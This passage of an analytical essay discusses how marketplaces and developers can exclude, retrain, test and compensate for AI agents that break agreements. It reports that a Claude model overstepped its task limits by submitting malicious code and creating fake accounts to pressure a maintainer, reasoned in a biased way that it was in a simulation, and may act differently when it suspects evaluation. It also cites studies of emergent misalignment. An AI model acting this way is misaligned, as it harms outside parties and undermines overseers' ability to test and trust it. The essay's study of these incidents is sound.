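*Reputation as a Solution to Cooperation Collapse in LLM-based MASs* (Ren, Fu et al., 2025) tested exclusion among language-model agents. Groups of 20 agents, all running GPT-4o mini, used a reputation system called RepuNet. After each encounter, an agent describes its partner's reputation in words, scores it from −1 to 1, and decides whether to gossip about the partner and whether to stay linked to it. The table gives cooperation rates in the last five rounds, averaged over five runs.

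| Scenario | No RepuNet | Gossip only | Reputations only | Full RepuNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prisoner's dilemma | 0.09 | 0.46 | 0.90 | 0.93 |
| Joining an energy-saving programme | 0.19 | 0.29 | 0.81 | 0.85 |
| Investing under an agreed split | 0.17 | 0.26 | 0.96 | 0.98 |

In the prisoner's dilemma, each player does better by cheating, whatever the other does, but both do better if neither cheats than if both do. The investment scenario is closest to the computing job. One agent promises another a share of the proceeds, receives that agent's money, and then keeps or breaks the promise.

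The increases are large, but exclusion may not be the main cause. Ren and colleagues tested the system without gossip and without reputations, but never without the power to cut links. In the energy scenario, each agent decided whether to join the programme, and losing its links did not force it to join. The rise from 0.19 to 0.85 therefore probably came from agents changing their decisions, which is closer to deterrence or persuasion. Exclusion could explain more of the result in the investment scenario, because an agent that nobody invests with has no promise to break.

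Gossip added little in any scenario. In the energy scenario, about 90% of it was positive, so a marketplace that relies on agents to warn one another about cheats may get few warnings.

### Agents that keep no memory, and agents that are merely faulty

*Deliberative Curation* (Johnson, 2026) proposes rules for agents that jointly maintain a knowledge base. Because many of these agents keep no memory between interactions, Johnson concludes that the system must enforce sanctions by controlling access. The proposed sanctions run from warnings through rate limits and suspended privileges to bans. They may deter agents that remember them and owners who pay attention, and they limit what the other agents can do.

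Johnson would quarantine faulty agents instead of punishing them. A quarantined agent's votes count for less and its contributions go into a low-priority queue, but the quarantine does not bring it closer to a ban. If its owner repairs it in time, it can return to full participation; otherwise, the ordinary sanctions apply.

Johnson looks for patterns in an agent's errors to tell whether it is faulty or dishonest. Random errors suggest a malfunction, while a consistent bias related to the quality of the material suggests manipulation. In the marketplace, a seller with an unreliable server would fail both cheap and expensive jobs, but a cheat would mostly skip the jobs that cost it the most. A clever cheat could skip jobs at random to look faulty, which is a good reason to limit how long a quarantine can last.

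These ideas are sensible but untested. Johnson ran a simulation of 100 agents 30 times in each of two scenarios and reports that no agent triggered a sanction. Removing the sanctions changed none of the results. The paper also gives a rate of 3% to 7% for honest or faulty agents receiving serious sanctions, which is hard to reconcile with no agent having triggered one. Johnson did not test the effect of quarantine separately.

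### Replacement by a fresh copy

An excluded seller can return as a fresh copy with a new identity. This weakens the limits that Perreau de Pinninck and colleagues proved, because those limits apply to each identity separately. A violator with ten neighbours could cheat ten times, return under a new name and start again.

Restricting newcomers slows this down but, as usual, also burdens the honest ones. Johnson would give all newcomers the smallest possible vote and no right to review other agents' work. Perreau de Pinninck and colleagues suggest marking new links as high risk, so that a newcomer can deal with its neighbour and earn trust but is not introduced to anyone else.

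A lasting exclusion has to cover whatever would produce the next bad copy. If the seller cheated because of its instructions, the marketplace can bar the owner who wrote them. If it cheated because of its model's weights, the marketplace may have to exclude the model until its developer fixes it, even though this also excludes honest sellers that run on it.

### Harm to those who relied on the agent

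Suppose a marketplace suspends a seller that has nine other prepaid orders in progress. If the seller has to stop work at once and cannot refund the money, the nine buyers are 630 worse off in total than if it had finished every order. If the seller would have completed half of the orders, letting it continue would have cost them only 315. A better suspension would stop the seller from taking new orders while it finishes the old ones. Nardin and colleagues describe a suspension of this kind, in which a regulator bars an electricity broker from signing new contracts for up to 30 days.

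Exclusion is harder when nobody else can do the work. In the same example, the broker cannot leave the energy provider that let it down, because no other provider in the region can supply enough power. Perreau de Pinninck and colleagues describe a similar problem in networks, where a violator that forms the only link between two groups of agents can threaten to cut them off from each other if anyone tries to exclude it. They remedy this by adding new links, and a marketplace could likewise make sure that buyers have more than one seller.

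### Why deletion is seldom necessary

A marketplace can readmit a useful seller it wrongly suspended, but nobody can restore a deleted agent unless somebody kept a copy. If a copy exists, the deletion has not fully incapacitated the agent. Deleting every copy also destroys evidence, since engineers can no longer run the agent to find out why it cheated.

Encrypting a model, as OpenAI did with its prototype after the Hugging Face attack, stops it from acting while preserving it for study or possible later use. Deleting the model adds protection only against somebody stealing or reactivating it, so deletion makes sense mainly for agents dangerous enough to justify losing them permanently.

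### Orders to delete models in the United States

American regulators have made firms delete AI models because of how the firms had obtained their data, not because of anything the models had done. In January 2021 the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces consumer protection law, announced a settlement with Everalbum, the developer of a photo app. The FTC alleged that Everalbum had deceived users about its use of facial recognition and about keeping the photos of people who had deactivated their accounts.

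The order required Everalbum to delete the models it had built with users' photos. According to Mintz (2024), an American law firm, the order covered any model developed "in whole or in part" with the improperly obtained data and set a 90-day deadline. A year later Everalbum, by then called Paravision, reported that it had complied.

Such an order incapacitates the software in the sense that a deleted model cannot recognise any more faces. But a model trained on properly obtained photos could do the same thing, and the Washington Legal Foundation (2021) asked whether Everalbum was free to build one. If it was, the order's main purpose cannot have been to stop the software from acting.

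The order looks more like a punishment of the firm, since an authority imposed a burden on it for misconduct. Rohit Chopra, then an FTC commissioner, justified the order slightly differently, saying Everalbum should "forfeit the fruits of its deception". World Privacy Forum's *FTC proposes precedent-setting face recognition settlement* similarly argues that a firm allowed to keep using such a model would keep what it gained by acting improperly. According to JOLT Digest, a Harvard law publication, Chopra contrasted the order with earlier cases in which Google paid $170 million and Facebook paid $5 billion but kept their algorithms.

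Taking away a gain is not necessarily a punishment. If the cheating seller has to give up the 30 it saved, it still keeps the 20 it would have earned honestly. But deleting every model built even partly with improper data can take away much more than the gain. A firm that trained a model on millions of proper photos and a few thousand improper ones would lose the whole model. Any loss beyond the firm's improper gain works as a penalty, whatever the FTC intended.

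In a 2026 case, deleting models was closer to giving up a gain than to punishment. Reuters' *AI company deleted OKCupid user photos, data after FTC scrutiny* (2026) reported that the AI company Clarifai had deleted 3 million photos from the dating site OkCupid and the facial-recognition models trained on them. OkCupid had supplied the photos in 2014 in breach of its own privacy policy. The FTC accused OkCupid of wrongdoing but not Clarifai, yet Clarifai lost its models, while OkCupid only had to agree not to misrepresent its privacy policies. The FTC had no power to fine OkCupid for the alleged violations.

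The FTC may be moving away from deletion. On the day it announced the OkCupid settlement, Commissioner Mark Meador said that people view deletions as "the more extreme measures", according to Law360's *US FTC could be headed away from data deletion remedies*.

An order to delete a model because it kept breaking agreements would be a clearer case of incapacitation. The regulator would still need to know that no copies remained, and in both the Everalbum and Clarifai cases the company itself confirmed the deletion. The developer could also train a replacement in the same way, and the replacement might break agreements too.

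## Rehabilitation: retraining an agent that broke its agreement

If a model keeps breaking agreements, its developer can try to rehabilitate it by changing its dispositions instead of deleting it. An owner can rewrite a selling agent's instructions in minutes, but if the tendency to cheat comes from the model's weights, somebody has to retrain the model.

### Negative reward, correction and punishment

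A negative reward is a number that a training program uses to make an action less likely. A correction changes an agent after a breach in order to prevent another. Punishment in the strict sense has to be a deliberate burden, although people often call negative rewards and corrections punishment too. Each of the three can occur without the others.

A developer may give a model millions of negative rewards before the model has made any agreement, so there is no breach to punish. An owner may correct a seller by adding a line to its instructions, which burdens nobody. If a marketplace fines an owner and the owner changes nothing, there has been punishment but no correction.

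A very simple learner shows what a negative reward does. Suppose a seller in training can either do a computing job or keep the buyer's money. It has a single score, s, and its probability of cheating is

p = 1 / (1 + e^(−s)).

When s is 0, the seller cheats half the time. After each choice, the training program changes s. It adds the reward multiplied by (1 − p) if the seller cheated, and subtracts the reward multiplied by p if the seller did the job. This is a small version of REINFORCE, a basic method of reinforcement learning.

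If the seller cheats and receives a reward of −1, s falls by 0.5 and the probability of cheating drops from 50% to 38%. A second penalised breach lowers it to 25%, and a third to 13%.

This calculation involves no blame, and it would work without a negative reward. If the seller had done the job at the start and received +1, s would also have fallen by 0.5, giving the same 38% chance of breaking the agreement. A developer could add 100 to every reward without changing the average effect on s, because the addition favours neither action. A reward of −1 is bad only in comparison with the alternatives, whereas a fine of 60 leaves the owner 60 poorer. We can't tell from the calculation whether some AI system might experience training as unpleasant, but the change in behaviour doesn't depend on that.

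A negative reward works less well when there are several ways to cheat. Suppose a similar learner keeps a separate score for each action and can also send the buyer a fake file. The table compares a reward of −1 for doing nothing with a correction that shows the learner the right action.

| | Does the job | Does nothing | Sends a fake file |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 40% | 40% | 20% |
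| After a negative reward for doing nothing | 56% | 21% | 23% |
| After one example of doing the job | 63% | 23% | 14% |

The negative reward makes the fake file more likely, because the probability taken from one action goes to all the others. Training on the example makes both kinds of cheating less likely. A language model has far more than three options, so a developer that penalises only the ways of cheating it knows about may encourage others.

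### The case for retraining

Rehabilitation looks better suited to software than to people. A prison can only try to influence an inmate, but a developer can change a model's weights directly. The change can also reach every copy. If one of a hundred copies of a seller breaks an agreement, correcting all of them is easier to defend than fining the ninety-nine that kept theirs. Retraining also doesn't have to deprive the seller of anything, since it can keep its account and go on trading. If all this is right, a marketplace that fines or suspends sellers is doing harm to get a result that retraining could have achieved without any.

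Each part of this argument is weaker than it looks. A developer can change weights directly, but no particular weight controls whether a model keeps its agreements, so the developer has to train the model on examples and then find out what else has changed. The change also doesn't reach every copy automatically, because an owner that has downloaded the old weights can keep using them. When it does reach every copy, any mistake in the retraining affects all of them.

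### How far a correction spreads

If a developer trains a seller to deliver computing jobs honestly, the seller should also become more honest about translations. Some of the best evidence that the effects of narrow training can spread comes from training that made models worse. In 2025 Betley and colleagues found that fine-tuning (further training) a model on insecure code could make it misbehave in unrelated conversations, which they called emergent misalignment.

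In *Overtrained, Not Misaligned*, Schreiber and Goldstein (2026) found that bad behaviour learned on one task spread consistently to others in only 2 of 12 open models, and that larger models were more susceptible. The spread also appeared late, after the model had almost finished learning the task. If good behaviour spreads in the same way, which they did not test, a short correction might improve an agent's behaviour only on the kind of job used in the retraining.

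*Is Persona Generalization Predictable?* (2026) suggests that developers can at least predict how a trained behaviour will spread. For any two subjects, the amount of the behaviour in one predicted the amount in the other, and this relationship was similar across model families and sizes. Updating only a network's final three layers could teach the intended behaviour without spreading unsafe behaviour elsewhere. But a developer correcting a fault usually wants the correction to spread, so an update designed to avoid side effects might also be too narrow to help.

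*Correct, Don't Delete* (2026) tested whether retraining could repair models that had become broadly misaligned after training on harmful medical advice. Brief training on corrected answers reduced the misalignment more than equally long ordinary training, without an unacceptable loss of performance on the original task. Corrected answers to other medical questions worked about as well as corrected answers to the questions that had caused the misalignment. A developer might therefore be able to repair a seller without finding the exact orders that taught it to cheat. But all the corrections were medical, so the result is not evidence that honesty in one trade carries over to another.

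Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, ran an experiment on a much larger model. In September 2026 it published an assessment of four incidents in which its models had broken into real outside systems during security exercises. In the most serious incident, Claude Mythos 5 kept concluding that it was in a simulation despite strong evidence that it was not. Anthropic calls this biased reasoning, because the model interpreted the evidence in whatever way allowed it to continue.

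Anthropic then resumed training from a midway version of Mythos 5, using a wider range of tasks about respecting limits. In one task, a legitimate obstacle makes the job impossible, and the model earns a reward only by accepting failure. Anthropic tested the result on 12 scenarios outside the training set, scoring biased reasoning from 1 (best) to 10. The average was 5.2 at the midpoint, 4.1 for the released Mythos 5, and 2.8 for the version trained with the extra tasks. The training carried over to new situations but did not eliminate the fault.

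### What retraining costs, and who decides

Anthropic already had early versions of these tasks when it first trained Mythos 5. It trained one version of the model with them and one without, and released the one without because employees found it much more usable and weak evidence suggested that the tasks made the model lazy. Anthropic now considers this a mistake that probably contributed to the model's unusual misalignment, and it no longer thinks the tasks were particularly responsible for the laziness.

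The worry about side effects was reasonable, even though it seems to have been wrong in this case. Suppose retraining reduces a seller's breaches from 10% of its jobs to 1%, but also makes it so cautious that it declines a fifth of its orders. Out of 100 orders, the results would be:

| | Before retraining | After retraining |
|---|---|---|
| Total gain to buyers | 1,300 | 1,544 |
| Total gain to the seller's owner | 2,300 | 1,624 |

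Buyers are better off, but the owner loses 676. Developers sell their models to owners, so a developer that listens to its customers may not fix the fault. The marketplace can't order the retraining, because the developer is usually not a party to the agreement or bound by the marketplace's rules. Rehabilitation may depend on deterrence. If each breach costs the owner enough, the owner will want a more honest model, and developers will have a reason to supply one.

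### Agents that behave well only when tested

Retraining might also teach an agent to recognise tests and behave well in them, without changing what it does elsewhere. In July 2026 the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), a government body, gave Mythos 5 a security exercise with internet access. According to UK AISI's *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (2026), the model submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to pressure the maintainer into accepting it, though no real-world harm resulted. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports unsanctioned actions in nine of the 43 runs.

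The model broke the limits of its task, not an agreement, but the follow-up tests are relevant to how anyone could recognise a reformed agent. In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's Behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) tested eight models in 100 simulated exercises and recorded how often each tried to deliver malicious code to an outsider. Anthropic ran a similar test that also counted acts such as faking an identity or deceiving a person.

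| Claude model | Tried to deliver malicious code (UK AISI) | Did something severely harmful (Anthropic) |
|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.8 | 8% | 39% |
| Mythos 5 | 60% | 82% |
| Opus 5 | 1% | 31% |
| Mythos 5.1 | 0.3% | 33% |
| Opus 5.5 | 0% | not included |

The models released after Mythos 5 did much better in both tests. But they also suspected far more often that they were being tested for alignment, meaning whether a model acts as its developers intend. Mythos 5 raised this possibility in only 2% of the UK AISI runs. Järviniemi and colleagues therefore could not confidently attribute the drop in attacks to better alignment. Counting the suspicions a model writes down doesn't settle the matter, because Anthropic reported at the release of Mythos 5 that the model did not always write down its awareness of being tested.

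The comparison is also between different models, not one model before and after a correction. Anthropic had not been tracking biased reasoning closely when it trained the newer models. Any real improvement came from general changes to training, not from a response to the incidents.

Checking whether an agent has reformed requires watching it act, because its answers to questions can differ from its behavior. Järviniemi and colleagues replayed the July incident, adding up to 16 pieces of information indicating that the maintainer was a real person outside the exercise. With all 16, Mythos 5 usually said when asked that an attack would cause real harm and was out of bounds, but when it resumed the task instead of answering questions, it attacked in every sample.

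### Penalties that state the rule

Mythos 5 could state a norm that it did not follow. An agent has internalised a norm when it follows the norm for its own sake, even when it expects no penalty for breaking it. Rehabilitation aims to get the agent to internalise the norm, and some researchers think a penalty can help if it comes with an explanation.

*Sanction as a Viable Tool for Promoting Cooperation* (Andrighetto and Villatoro, 2011) distinguishes a penalty that only makes the offender worse off from one that also carries a message to the offender, and perhaps to onlookers, that the offender has violated a norm. It uses "sanction" only for the second kind. "Bare penalty" and "explained penalty" are clearer names.

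*The Normative Power of Sanction*, by Andrighetto and Villatoro, describes a simulation in which 100 agents repeatedly play a prisoner's dilemma. Two cooperators get 3 each and two cheats get 1 each, while an agent that cheats a cooperator gets 5 and the cooperator gets nothing. Agents that cooperated can then penalise those that cheated. An agent's willingness to cooperate depends on its payoffs and on the norm's salience, which is how much the norm seems to the agent to matter in the group. Salience is calculated from a running total. A penalty with an explanation adds 0.99 to this total, a penalty without one adds 0.33, and seeing a cheat go unpenalised subtracts 0.66.

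A penalty of 3 reduces the gain from cheating a cooperator to 2, just below the 3 for cooperating. With penalties of this size, cooperation took hold only when agents explained them and at least 70 of the 100 agents held the norm from the start. Penalties without explanations had to be larger to work. *Dynamic Sanctioning for Robust and Cost-Efficient Norm Compliance* (Villatoro, Andrighetto and colleagues, 2011) reports that, in a later version of the model, explained penalties achieved cooperation at a social cost 32% lower on average than bare ones and made the population more resilient to sudden changes. An agent with a highly salient norm tends to keep complying for a while even if enforcement weakens.

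The simulated agents responded better to explanations partly because their designers made a penalty with an explanation count three times as much as one without. The simulations show what follows from that assumption but cannot confirm it. Experiments with people give it some support. *Punish and Voice* (Andrighetto, Brandts and colleagues, 2013) found that combining material penalties with a statement of the norm produced higher and more stable cooperation than either did alone, and at a lower cost to the group.

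A penalty can fail to convey its message if the punisher profits from it. *Profitable third-party punishment destabilizes cooperation* reports experiments in which people divided money with someone else and a third person could fine them. Paying the third person to impose fines damaged cooperation. In an experiment with 1,011 people, the damage disappeared when the rules allowed fines only for those who kept all the money. A marketplace that keeps the fines it collects should therefore publish exactly which breaches it can penalise.

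For a language-model seller, an explained penalty might be a notice naming the commitment it broke and what it should have done. Okamoto and colleagues' tests of purchasing assistants indirectly support this approach, since a plain command worked better than a small fine on most of them. But a notice affects the seller only while it remains in the text the model is given. The developer would have to train the model on the corrected behaviour to produce anything like lasting internalisation.

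### Punishment as moral education

Some philosophers justify punishment itself as a kind of teaching. Jean Hampton argued in 1984 that punishment should help offenders understand why what they did was wrong. She compared punishment to an electric fence. An animal that touches the fence learns only to stay away from it, but a person can also ask why somebody put it there.

An explained penalty fits Hampton's moral education theory better than retraining. She held that the offender must be free to consider the lesson and reject it, but retraining changes a model's weights whether or not the model understands the lesson. Retraining is therefore closer to conditioning, which she wanted to keep separate from moral education.

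Critics ask why the lesson has to hurt. Defenders can answer that a burden shows people how serious the wrong was in a way that a lecture would not. This is a weak reason to penalise a seller whose developer can correct it without imposing a burden on it. It is a better reason to penalise an owner who told the seller to cheat, because the owner can understand the lesson and might ignore a lecture.

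### Probation as a test of reform

After retraining, the marketplace needs to find out whether the seller has changed. Probation lets it trade again under closer supervision, and ends once the seller has a good enough record.

The length of the probation should depend on how small a breach rate the marketplace wants to detect. A seller that still cheats on one job in ten has less than a 5% chance of completing 29 jobs in a row honestly. If it cheats on one job in a hundred, it takes 299 jobs for that chance to fall below 5%. A person might need years to complete that many jobs, but many copies of the retrained seller could do it in a day.

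Probation is safest when buyers pay only on delivery, but a clean record on those terms is weak evidence of what the seller will do when paid in advance. So some of the orders have to be prepaid. If the seller still cheats on one job in ten, 29 prepaid orders would cost buyers an average of 145 in lost payments, which a bond of 150 would just cover. A larger bond would be prudent, since the actual losses could exceed the average.

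A seller that knows it is on probation may also behave well only until the probation ends. Similarly, two earlier Claude models did not spontaneously try to sabotage safety research in UK AISI's tests, but UK AISI could not rule out that they behaved differently because they knew they were being evaluated. The marketplace should run the probation on ordinary orders from real buyers, leave any mention of it out of the text the seller reads, and continue random checks afterwards. An owner could still tell the seller about the probation, but this would hide a fault that will later cost the owner money.

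### Reformed or replaced

A person who leaves prison reformed is still the person who committed the crime, but it is less clear that a heavily retrained model is still the agent that broke the agreement. A retrained selling agent may have the same account and saved notes but make very different choices.

The amount of retraining is a poor guide to whether an agent is still the same one. *Character as a Latent Variable in Large Language Models* (2026) discusses evidence that narrow fine-tuning can change a model's behaviour in a coherent and lasting way across many subjects. A little training might therefore change most of what people would call a model's character, while a lot of training on something else might leave it unchanged. Copying makes the question harder. Anthropic trained its two versions of Mythos 5 from the same half-trained model, and neither is obviously more its continuation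 than the other.

A marketplace can avoid most of this problem by separating what an owner owes for past breaches from predictions of how its seller will behave. Suppose a seller broke 12 of its first 100 agreements before its developer retrained it. Its owner still owes whatever it owed for those breaches, whether the seller has been reformed or replaced. But buyers deciding whether to trust the seller now should rely mainly on what the new version has done since. The marketplace can show both records and the date of the retraining. If it erased the old record, an owner could let its seller cheat, retrain it slightly and start again with a clean record, just as if it had reset the seller's identity.

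## Restoration: repair and compensation for the injured party

Restoration concerns the loss to the buyer that paid 50 and never received its job, and who should repair that loss. Retraining the seller may protect its future buyers, but it does not repair this buyer's loss.

### Restitution and restorative justice

In 1977 the legal theorist Randy Barnett proposed replacing punishment with restitution. He argued that a crime wrongs its victim, not society, so the offender owes the victim a debt, which full compensation settles. In the same year the criminologist Nils Christie complained that lawyers and officials take conflicts away from the people involved, who then lose the chance to work out what happened and what should follow. His work helped inspire restorative justice, which often brings offenders and victims together. The criminologist John Braithwaite, one of its best-known supporters,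 wants offenders to acknowledge the harm they did and communities to condemn the act without casting out the offender.

Restitution works for software almost unchanged, because a marketplace can move money between accounts whatever the agents are like. Only parts of restorative justice carry over. A buyer agent probably does not value an admission of wrongdoing for its own sake, as a human victim may, but an early admission lets it stop waiting and hire another seller. *SecondChance* (2026), a benchmark for how AI agents recover from their own errors, counts a recovery as complete only if the agent tells the user about the error. A stricter standard also requires the agent to describe the correction and get the user's consent before making it.

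Consent is useful between programs too. When a seller misses its deadline, the buyer may prefer either a late job or a refund, and the seller has to ask which. Two programs have repaired their relationship when they will trade again on normal terms. There is no obvious counterpart to remorse, or to the restorative justice meeting meant to produce it. However, the programs' owners are people or firms run by people, and they could hold such a meeting after a serious breach.

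### How agreements provide for repair

In contract law, a breach usually creates a new obligation to pay damages. Letia and Groza build this into agent commitments. When a deadline passes without performance, a rule creates a second commitment that requires the agent in breach to pay. The agent owes less if it announces earlier that it will not perform, so it has a reason not to hide the problem.

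An agent can also break its commitment to repair the harm. In *Specifying and Enforcing Norms in Artificial Institutions*, Fornara and Colombetti (2008) therefore track whether the agent makes the repair. They distinguish active sanctions, which the agent in breach should carry out itself, from passive sanctions, which a breach authorises others to impose. Paying compensation is an active sanction, while lowering the agent's reputation score is a passive one. If the agent carries out the active sanction in time, its commitment changes from "violated" to "extinguished". Otherwise the commitment becomes "irrecoverable". Passive sanctions do not affect this status, because the agent is not responsible for whether others impose them.

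For the computing job, the active sanction might be to pay the buyer 70 within a day. A designer could add a rule that takes the money from the seller's bond if the commitment becomes irrecoverable. An agent whose duty is to enforce a sanction might neglect that duty too, so the chain of obligations has to end somewhere. Fornara and Colombetti suggest letting the system impose the sanctions that must not fail. They represent the system as a special agent that makes no decisions and only follows rules fixed in advance.

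An agent can extinguish a violation without repairing the harm. Fornara and Colombetti give the example of a Dutch auction, in which the price falls until somebody accepts it. An auctioneer that fails to lower the price in time can extinguish its violation by paying a fine to the system, but the bidders it kept waiting get nothing. The payment would count as restoration only if it went to those bidders.

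### Two measures of compensation

The buyer of the computing job might be compensated with either reliance damages or expectation damages. Reliance damages restore the buyer's position before the deal, which here means a refund of 50. Expectation damages give the buyer the 70 that a finished job would have been worth to it. If the buyer had also spent 5 preparing its data, reliance damages would rise to 55, but expectation damages would stay at 70 because the buyer would have spent the 5 even if the seller had kept its promise.

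According to Letia and Groza, common-law courts usually award expectation damages for breach of contract and reserve reliance damages for cases where someone acted on a promise made without asking for anything in return. Expectation damages are hard to verify in a marketplace. The operator can see that the buyer paid 50, but not that the job was worth 70 to the buyer, and a dishonest buyer might claim 200. The agreement can prevent this dispute by fixing the amount of damages in advance.

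Compensation may also deter breaches. If the marketplace makes the seller pay in half of all cases, a refund of 50 costs the seller 25 on average, and a payment of 70 costs it 35. Cheating saves it 30, so only the larger payment deters it. If the seller has to pay in only 40% of cases, the averages fall to 20 and 28, and neither payment deters it. A large enough payment would, but the buyer has lost only 70, so any amount above 70 would be a penalty, not compensation.

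### When a breach leaves nobody worse off

Suppose the price of computing power jumps after the seller has agreed to do the job. The table shows the results if the job now costs the seller 60 or 90 instead of 30.

| Cost of the job | What the seller does | Seller | Buyer | Both together |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60 | Finishes the job | −10 | +20 | +10 |
| 60 | Refunds 50 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 60 | Pays 70 | −20 | +20 | 0 |
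| 90 | Finishes the job | −40 | +20 | −20 |
| 90 | Refunds 50 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 90 | Pays 70 | −20 | +20 | 0 |

If finishing the job would cost the seller 90, the seller does better by paying the buyer 70 instead, and the buyer is no worse off. Legal economists call this an efficient breach, because finishing the job would use up 90 to produce something worth 70. If finishing would cost only 60, the job is still worth doing, and a seller that would otherwise owe 70 will do it. A seller that owes only a refund will break the agreement in both cases. Expectation damages therefore lead the seller to finish the job exactly when it is worth more than it costs. Letia and Groza give a similar reason why courts prefer damages to orders to perform, which is that such orders can harm the party in breach unnecessarily.

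The argument depends on the seller actually paying. If hiding a breach let the seller escape payment half the time, the marketplace would have to charge more than 140 for a hidden breach it discovered to make admitting the breach cheaper. The amount above 70 would be a penalty for concealment.

### Paying a set price for release

In *Leveled Commitment Contracts and Strategic Breach*, Sandholm and Lesser (2001) propose leveled commitment contracts, which let either party back out at any time by paying the other a sum they fixed at the start. A higher sum makes the commitment firmer.

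The alternative to a release price is to list every event that would excuse a party, but Sandholm and Lesser see three problems with such lists. Nobody can foresee all the relevant events, the number of combinations quickly becomes unmanageable, and a party may lie about an event that only it can observe. With a release price, the seller can get out of the contract by paying, without having to prove that its costs rose.

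Sandholm and Lesser show that these contracts can increase both parties' expected gains and can make deals possible that no fully binding contract could. Suppose a job has a 70% chance of costing the seller 90 and a 30% chance of costing 30. The average cost is 72, but the job is worth only 70 to the buyer, so no fixed price would make a binding contract worthwhile for both sides. Suppose instead that the buyer pays 50 and the seller can back out by refunding the 50 and paying another 5. The seller will do the job if it costs 30 and back out if it costs 90. On average, the seller gains 2.50 and the buyer gains 9.50.

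Software agents have further uses for this flexibility. A seller can bid based on a rough estimate and work out the cost carefully only if it wins. A buyer can offer the same job to several sellers at once, then pay to release all but one of those that accept.

The release price has to be right, however. If the job turns out to cost 60, a seller that can leave for 55 will do so because it loses 5 instead of 10, but the buyer then gains only 5 instead of 20. Agents may also hold out when they should leave. If both parties want to end the contract, each would prefer that the other pay, so they may carry out a deal that neither wants. Sandholm and Lesser's results account for such behaviour.

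A common objection is that a release price turns a promise into an option. The American judge Oliver Wendell Holmes came close to accepting this for all contracts in 1897, when he wrote that the duty to keep a contract means only a prediction that you will pay damages if you break it. Many people would answer that someone who promises to do a job owes the job itself. *Who May Release an Agent's Promise?* (2026), a study of AI agents in group chats, tests whether the agents follow the everyday rule that only the person owed a promise, or someone that person names, can release the agent from it. Adding this rule to the agents' instructions reduced unauthorised releases.

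The objection is weak against leveled commitment contracts, because the buyer agreed to the release price before the deal began. It is stronger against an efficient breach of an agreement with no such price, because the seller then releases itself without the buyer's consent and decides for the buyer that 70 is as good as the job. Marketplaces can address this by letting buyers choose the terms of release. A buyer with a critical deadline could insist on a release price of 500 and expect to pay more for the job.

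### How much an apology must cost

Compensation can also keep an agreement going. Martinez-Vaquero, Han and colleagues (2015), in *Apology and forgiveness evolve to resolve failures in cooperative agreements*, simulated 100 agents that met in pairs for an average of ten rounds. In each round, an agent could help its partner, in which case it lost 1 and the partner gained 2. Before the first round, an agent could pay 0.25 to propose that both help in every round. Agents sometimes mistakenly failed to help. The first failure ended the agreement, and the agent at fault paid its partner 4. Over time, agents tended to copy strategies that earned more.

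Without apologies, the most successful agents kept an agreement until it was broken, then refused to help that partner again. This revenge made cooperation more common overall, but one mistake could ruin a profitable relationship. In a version with apologies, an agent that had failed to help could apologise by paying its partner a set amount, and the agreement then continued.

Apologies worked best when they cost more than the 1 an agent saved by not helping, but less than the 4 it owed if the agreement ended. When they cost less than 1, agents that never helped and always apologised took over, because an agent that saves 1 and pays 0.5 to apologise gains 0.5 every round. There was then less cooperation than without apologies. Apologies costing somewhat more than 4 still worked, but at around 7, with a 10% error rate, revenge became the better strategy again. In a version where agents set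 their own terms, those that demanded larger apologies than they offered always did badly.

For the computing job, this suggests an apology costing between 30 and 70. A seller that failed by mistake might pay 40 and keep its customer, while one that cheated on purpose would lose 10 each time. But the simulated agents noticed every failure. If a buyer noticed only half, an apology would have to cost more than 60 to keep out sellers that cheat and apologise only when caught. The lower limit follows from arithmetic and should hold widely, but the upper limit depends on the simulation's settings.

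Apologies can also work if they are impossible to fake, according to *When It's Good to Feel Bad*, which models the evolution of guilt. Such apologies may be easier for software than for people. For example, a signed record from a hosting company showing that the seller's server failed could distinguish an accident from cheating with very little effort.

### Apologies between language-model agents

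*From Apology to Action* (Ufeoshi, Di Stefano and colleagues, 2026) tested apologies on four language models in a game where each agent tries to collect as few penalty points as possible. Two agents running the same model read in their prompts how their last round had ended. Each could then apologise, and in one experiment could also take over some of the other's penalty points as compensation. Both then chose whether to cooperate or cheat in the next round. The table covers the trials in which one agent had cheated a cooperative partner.

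| Model | Cheat paid compensation | Average payment | Cheat then cooperated | Victim then cooperated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 29 of 30 | 4.4 | 100% | 100% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 8 of 30 | 5.0 | 100% | 100% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 14 of 30 | 3.7 | 36% | 43% |
| Mistral Large 3 | 30 of 30 | 3.5 | 60% | 3% |

The last two columns cover only trials in which the agent that cheated paid compensation. Cooperation followed compensation in only two of the four models. Mistral agents that cheated always paid, yet their victims almost always cheated them in the next round. With Claude, both agents cooperated after 3 of the 14 apologies that came with payment and after 9 of the 16 that did not.

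The payments may have been too small. In two of the three versions of the game, the victim had received 8 more points than if both agents had cooperated, and in the third, 5 more. In most cases, the average payment repaired only part of this damage. The agents also had little reason to take the payments into account, since the payments affected no later scores and each trial ended after one more choice. Because the agents decided whether to pay, the experiment can't show what effect the payments had.

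An apology can be a poor guide to what an agent will do next. In trials without compensation or any earlier history, Mistral agents apologised in all 30 trials after their partner had cheated them. The partner apologised too, and then both cheated in all 30. A marketplace deciding whether to trust a seller after a breach should ignore the seller's apologies and look at what the seller paid and how it behaved afterwards.

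### Escrow and disputes

Escrow leaves 20 of the buyer's loss uncovered, and someone still has to decide whether the seller delivered what it promised. In *Law at the Speed of AI*, Blycha, Myint and colleagues (2026) propose that firms settle both points by contract before their agents deal with each other. The contract would specify whether a guarantee, escrow or insurance covers losses, and how to resolve disputes.

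*Bonded Recourse for Smart-Contract Settlement of Compensable Agent Side Effects* (Bindschaedler, Botha and Siebenbrunner, 2026) describes Recourse, a prototype for agents that work on other firms' systems and may, for example, delete too much of a database. Before the agent acts, its operator registers what the agent may change, how to undo a mistake, and a formula for compensation with a maximum amount. The operator also deposits a bond on a blockchain.

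If something goes wrong, Recourse first tries to undo the damage and then pays for any remaining loss. The same order would often suit the computing job. If the delay costs the buyer 15, the seller can spend 30 to finish the job and pay the buyer 15. This leaves the buyer as well off as a payment of 70 would, but the seller spends only 45.

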